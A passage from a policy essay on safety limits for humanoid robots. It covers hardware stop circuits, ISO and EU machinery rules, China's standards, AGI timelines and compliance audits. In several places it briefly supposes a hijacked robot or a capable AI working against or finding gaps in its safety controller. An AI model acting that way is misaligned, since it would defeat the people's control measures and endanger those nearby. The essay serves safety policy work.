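| Small motors, fixed gears, low mass, wheels instead of legs | At manufacture only | Changing them means building a new robot |
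| Lines that cut torque, and separate wiring for safety sensors | At manufacture; later only at high cost | They run through the limbs and motor drives |
| Secure boot and one-time fuses | At manufacture | The owner can't trust a chip that ran unchecked code first |
| Safety controller and stop receiver | Later, if the maker left space and connectors | They plug into the wiring above |
| Padding, paddle grippers, a button on the back | Later, in a workshop | They bolt on |
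| Speed settings, task lists, shift permits | Later, by update or key | They are numbers and short programs |
| Beacons, wall buttons, padlocks, fences | At any time | They are outside the robot |

The measure in the second row probably gives the best return. A few metres of wire and a spare connector add little to the price of a new robot, and without them nobody can add a proper safety controller later. A maker who doubts that customers will pay for the controller can still install the wiring and connector.

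Even after buying robots, a site can add many of the measures that protect people. A warehouse whose robots have poor limits can still put up fences and lock its valves, but a family with a humanoid in the kitchen has fewer such options.

### What the ISO standards cover

ISO 10218:2025 requires industrial robots to have an emergency stop and a protective stop. ISO 13482 also requires stop functions for service robots, such as those that fetch things or support people at home. Both standards rely on grades such as performance levels, and a robot can reach a high grade without being tested against an AI that searches for gaps.

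Neither standard was written for a machine that falls over when its power fails. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover such machines. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, a stage at which national experts comment before the wider vote. According to Novanta, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

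The draft's narrow scope leaves out settings where a hijacked robot could do some of its worst harm. It covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid in a home, hospital or shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a remote operator controls entirely, places with potentially explosive gas or dust, and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

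The draft also addresses misuse only where the manufacturer could reasonably foresee it. Overloading the gripper is clearly foreseeable. The detailed clauses, which the working group has yet to write, will determine whether the draft also covers hijacking or an AI that works against its limits. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow.

Factories are making humanoid robots in large numbers before the standards for them are finished. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reported that the group's leader, Aaron Prather, expected finished standards in 18 to 36 months, or between March 2027 and September 2028. Oitzman concluded that makers could not deploy humanoids in volume before 2027 and hoped the delay would ease the pressure to rush. Chinese factories then made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Oitzman's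 conclusion may still hold for robots that work right beside people, since many of those 40,000 may not work that way.

### Europe's machinery rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation is the closest thing to a law on robot safety controllers. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that makers will at no point be able to choose between the two. Some older documents give 14 January, but IBF Solutions shows that the EU later corrected that date. Machines that reached the market under the directive can stay on sale.

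The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. For a two-legged robot, kneeling fits that wording better than cutting power instantly.

One clause covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This comes close to the proposal's principle that the AI can't loosen a limit beneath it. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before delivery, as most robot foundation models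 do.

Makers can assess many machines themselves, but some need an outside assessor. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* says at least six categories of product need one, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* says machines with such safety systems built in also need one.

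That gives makers a reason to keep the safety controller simple. If the warehouse robot detects people with basic distance sensors and fixed code, its maker avoids this outside assessment. A system like Halos, in which an AI program's reports can switch off a forklift's protection, looks much more likely to need it. But a robot with a very powerful AI above a simple controller may never undergo outside assessment, even though a capable AI is the most likely to find a gap in that controller.

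The rules on modification partly cover replacing a robot's AI. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" legally becomes the manufacturer and has to assess the machine again, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. The definition includes digital changes that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to need new protective measures. But it excludes changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned, so a manufacturer that advertises that customers can install any AI might argue that no replacement is a substantial modification.

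The regulation also requires "protection against corruption", which brings tampering and hacking into machine safety. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives have asked for more time because the standard that would explain how to comply was still in development. Their complaint is fair, because a small maker can't easily design to a three-word legal requirement without that standard.

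### The postponed AI duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including providing a stop button or similar procedure that lets a person halt the system in a safe state. It does not require the stop to bypass the AI's own software.

Those duties will now apply later. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026. A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk AI and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

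The change also means that the high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machines, according to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months from January 2027, a robot sold in Europe will have to meet the general machinery rules, including the clause on self-evolving behaviour, but not the more detailed duties for high-risk AI.

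A single set of rules is probably better for robots in the long run, because machine-safety engineers are used to asking what happens when a part fails, and makers won't have to pass two overlapping assessments. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbied for the change, claims in *AI omnibus* (2026) that it saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. Given that lobbying, the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

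### China's guidelines and its "emotional mode" switch

Chinese rules matter most for the hardware, because Chinese factories make most of the world's humanoids. On 28 February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a framework for the field's standards. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists the framework's six areas, including safety and ethics, and mentions an initial list of 52 standards. A framework like this sets out what standards committees should write, but it places no duty on robot makers.

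The first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, told Beijing Daily that the numbers are minimums. For example, a humanoid must be able to walk at 1 m/s or more with no load, and should be able to move at least 15 kg. So these standards push makers towards faster and stronger robots.

They also include one limit, a recommended maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, by the contact formula, the warehouse robot would hit someone's chest with about 340 N, even counting only half its mass. That is more than the 280 N allowed for a brief bump.

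On 30 November 2026 China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, people must be able to stop a robot at all times, and developers must provide ways to intervene manually and take over control. Robots that keep learning need dedicated oversight that defines which decisions the robot makes, which a person makes, and the points at which a person has to confirm.

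ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that the guidelines also say developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a new use, and repeat the ethics review if necessary. This trigger is broader than the EU's, which exempts changes the maker planned. But these are guidelines for research and development, and a developer could apparently satisfy the part on stopping with a command that passes through the AI's software.

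Two days later the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards and invited public comment on the plans from 3 to 9 December (MIIT, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists their subjects as ethics, electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine.

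According to Xinhua, the switch in that headline would turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. The ethics standard would require it, along with other measures to stop users from becoming emotionally dependent. It is not a kill switch, because a robot with its emotional mode off could still walk, lift and grip. A physical stop would belong in the mechanical or electrical standard. The ministry has only proposed to start work on those standards, so it is unclear whether they will require a stop that is independent of the AI.

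Other parts of the plan could support such a stop. The cryptography standard could cover signed stop messages and permits. The ethics standard would give each robot a unique identifier that nobody can alter, which would help inspectors find every robot with a known flaw.

### The calendar and the forecasts

According to RIA Novosti, the Chinese plan allows 18 months to develop each standard. If work starts promptly, all nine would be ready around the same time as ISO 25785-1 and the EU's AI requirements for machinery.

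| Date | What takes effect or is due |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | EU Machinery Regulation |
| 1 April 2027 | China's first six national humanoid standards |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI |
| Mid-2028 | ISO 25785-1, and China's nine mandatory standards if they keep to schedule |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements in the EU Machinery Regulation |

Forecasts of general AI range from soon after these dates to decades later, partly because forecasters define it differently. Vermeer and colleagues define it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They find no expert consensus, citing a projection by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it could arrive before 2030, and surveys of AI researchers that suggest it may be further off.

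Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee forecast a more demanding milestone, AI that could keep itself going with no people at all. Cotra thinks it will probably come within 10 years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. On either forecast, AI that could do most intellectual tasks would probably come earlier.

If general AI arrived at the end of 2029, makers would have had about 18 months under the new rules. In the example of doubling sales, a third of all humanoids would have left the factory before the rules existed. Early action would help most in this case. If general AI took ten years to arrive, those robots would be at least eight years old, and most would probably have been scrapped. On Lee's timescale, builders will replace robot bodies several times before general AI arrives, and the limits chosen now will matter mainly for accidents.

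Weak arms, the wiring for a safety controller and a stop that lowers the robot gently are worth having under any of these forecasts because they prevent accidents. A memory cap doesn't prevent accidents, so it helps only if general AI arrives within the robot's lifetime and needs more memory than the cap allows.

### Bans, liability and what they cost

American federal law has no close equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Employers have a general duty to protect staff from recognised hazards, and people injured by a robot can sue its maker, but a maker generally doesn't have to show before sale that the robot's stop function works. American factories use ISO's standards mostly because buyers and insurers ask for them.

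Vermeer and colleagues set out options for the United States, from liability and mandatory security standards to outright bans. The restrictions would depend on the robot and where it is used. A robot vacuum cleaner would need few rules in an office but would be banned from a military command centre. A robot that combines mobility, dexterous hands and enough computing power for AGI might need careful regulation in general and a ban in some sensitive places.

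The researchers recommend banning a few things in every civilian setting, above all the production and sale of armed, generally capable robots run by AGI. Civilian buyers would lose little from that ban. The researchers would also consider banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk.

A broad ban on mobile robots with good hands and powerful computers would cost far more, because humanoid makers are trying to sell that combination. The researchers admit that few if any restrictions on capabilities are "no regrets" options, but also say that policymakers will probably not regret acting early. Both claims can be true if the early steps cost little. A robot required to have an independent stop circuit can still do nearly all its work, whereas a ban on hands would prevent much of that work.

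Under liability law, makers choose their own designs and pay for the harm those designs cause. This works well for harms like a broken wrist or a damaged refrigerator, but badly for an attack that uses 100,000 robots at once, because the damage could far exceed everything the maker owns. A rule that applies before sale is better for that risk.

The researchers also want dedicated institutions, and point to American aviation bodies as imperfect precedents. Congress created two of these only after disasters. The Federal Aviation Administration followed a series of mid-air collisions in 1958, and the Transportation Security Administration followed the attacks of September 2001. This history is a little discouraging for anyone who wants robot regulators in place before the first disaster.

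### Checking that robots comply

Vermeer and colleagues warn that audits might be hard to scale to so many robots. Sampling makes audits of hardware limits easier. By the 3/N rule for failure-free trials, if inspectors pick 300 robots at random and all have the required stop circuit, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the fleet lack it. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 inspections, whether the fleet has 100,000 robots or ten million. At an hour each, those inspections would occupy about two people for a year.

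Inspectors need a complete list of robots to sample from, which is one use for unique identifiers. Sampling misses robots that aren't on the list, such as those from a workshop that ignores the rules. It also works less well for software, because an owner can change a setting the day after the inspection. This is another reason for regulators to concentrate on wiring and motors.

### Competition between makers and countries

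Fixed safety costs are hardest on small makers. If the €600,000 that DIGITALEUROPE claims were the price of an extra assessment, it would add €6,000 to each robot for a firm that sells 100 a year and €60 for one that sells 10,000. Requiring every maker to pay for its own full assessment could therefore leave the market to a few large companies, many of them Chinese. If several makers used a safety module that one supplier had certified, each would pay less, but any flaw in the module would affect all their robots.

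Countries worry about competition too. If only one country requires limits, its makers may lose sales abroad to stronger or cheaper robots. The country can keep them competitive at home by applying the same rule to imports, as Vermeer and colleagues suggest. If its market is large, foreign makers then have a reason to comply, and a maker with a single production line will often fit the same wiring to every robot it builds.

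China's proposed mandatory standards could have this effect on a large scale. Three big humanoid makers, UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, are helping to draft the standard on ethics, according to Stan. Chinese law lets exports follow the buyer's contract instead, so a foreign customer could still order robots without the limits. A country that wants the limits has to require them in its own import rules.

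China will also require exporters to get a licence to ship certain legged robots, joints and software from 29 December 2026, Global Times reports. The stated reason is their possible military use, and the announcement does not mention stops or safety controllers. But a licensing office has to know what each shipment contains, so if importing countries asked for a stop circuit, the office could later check for one at little extra cost.
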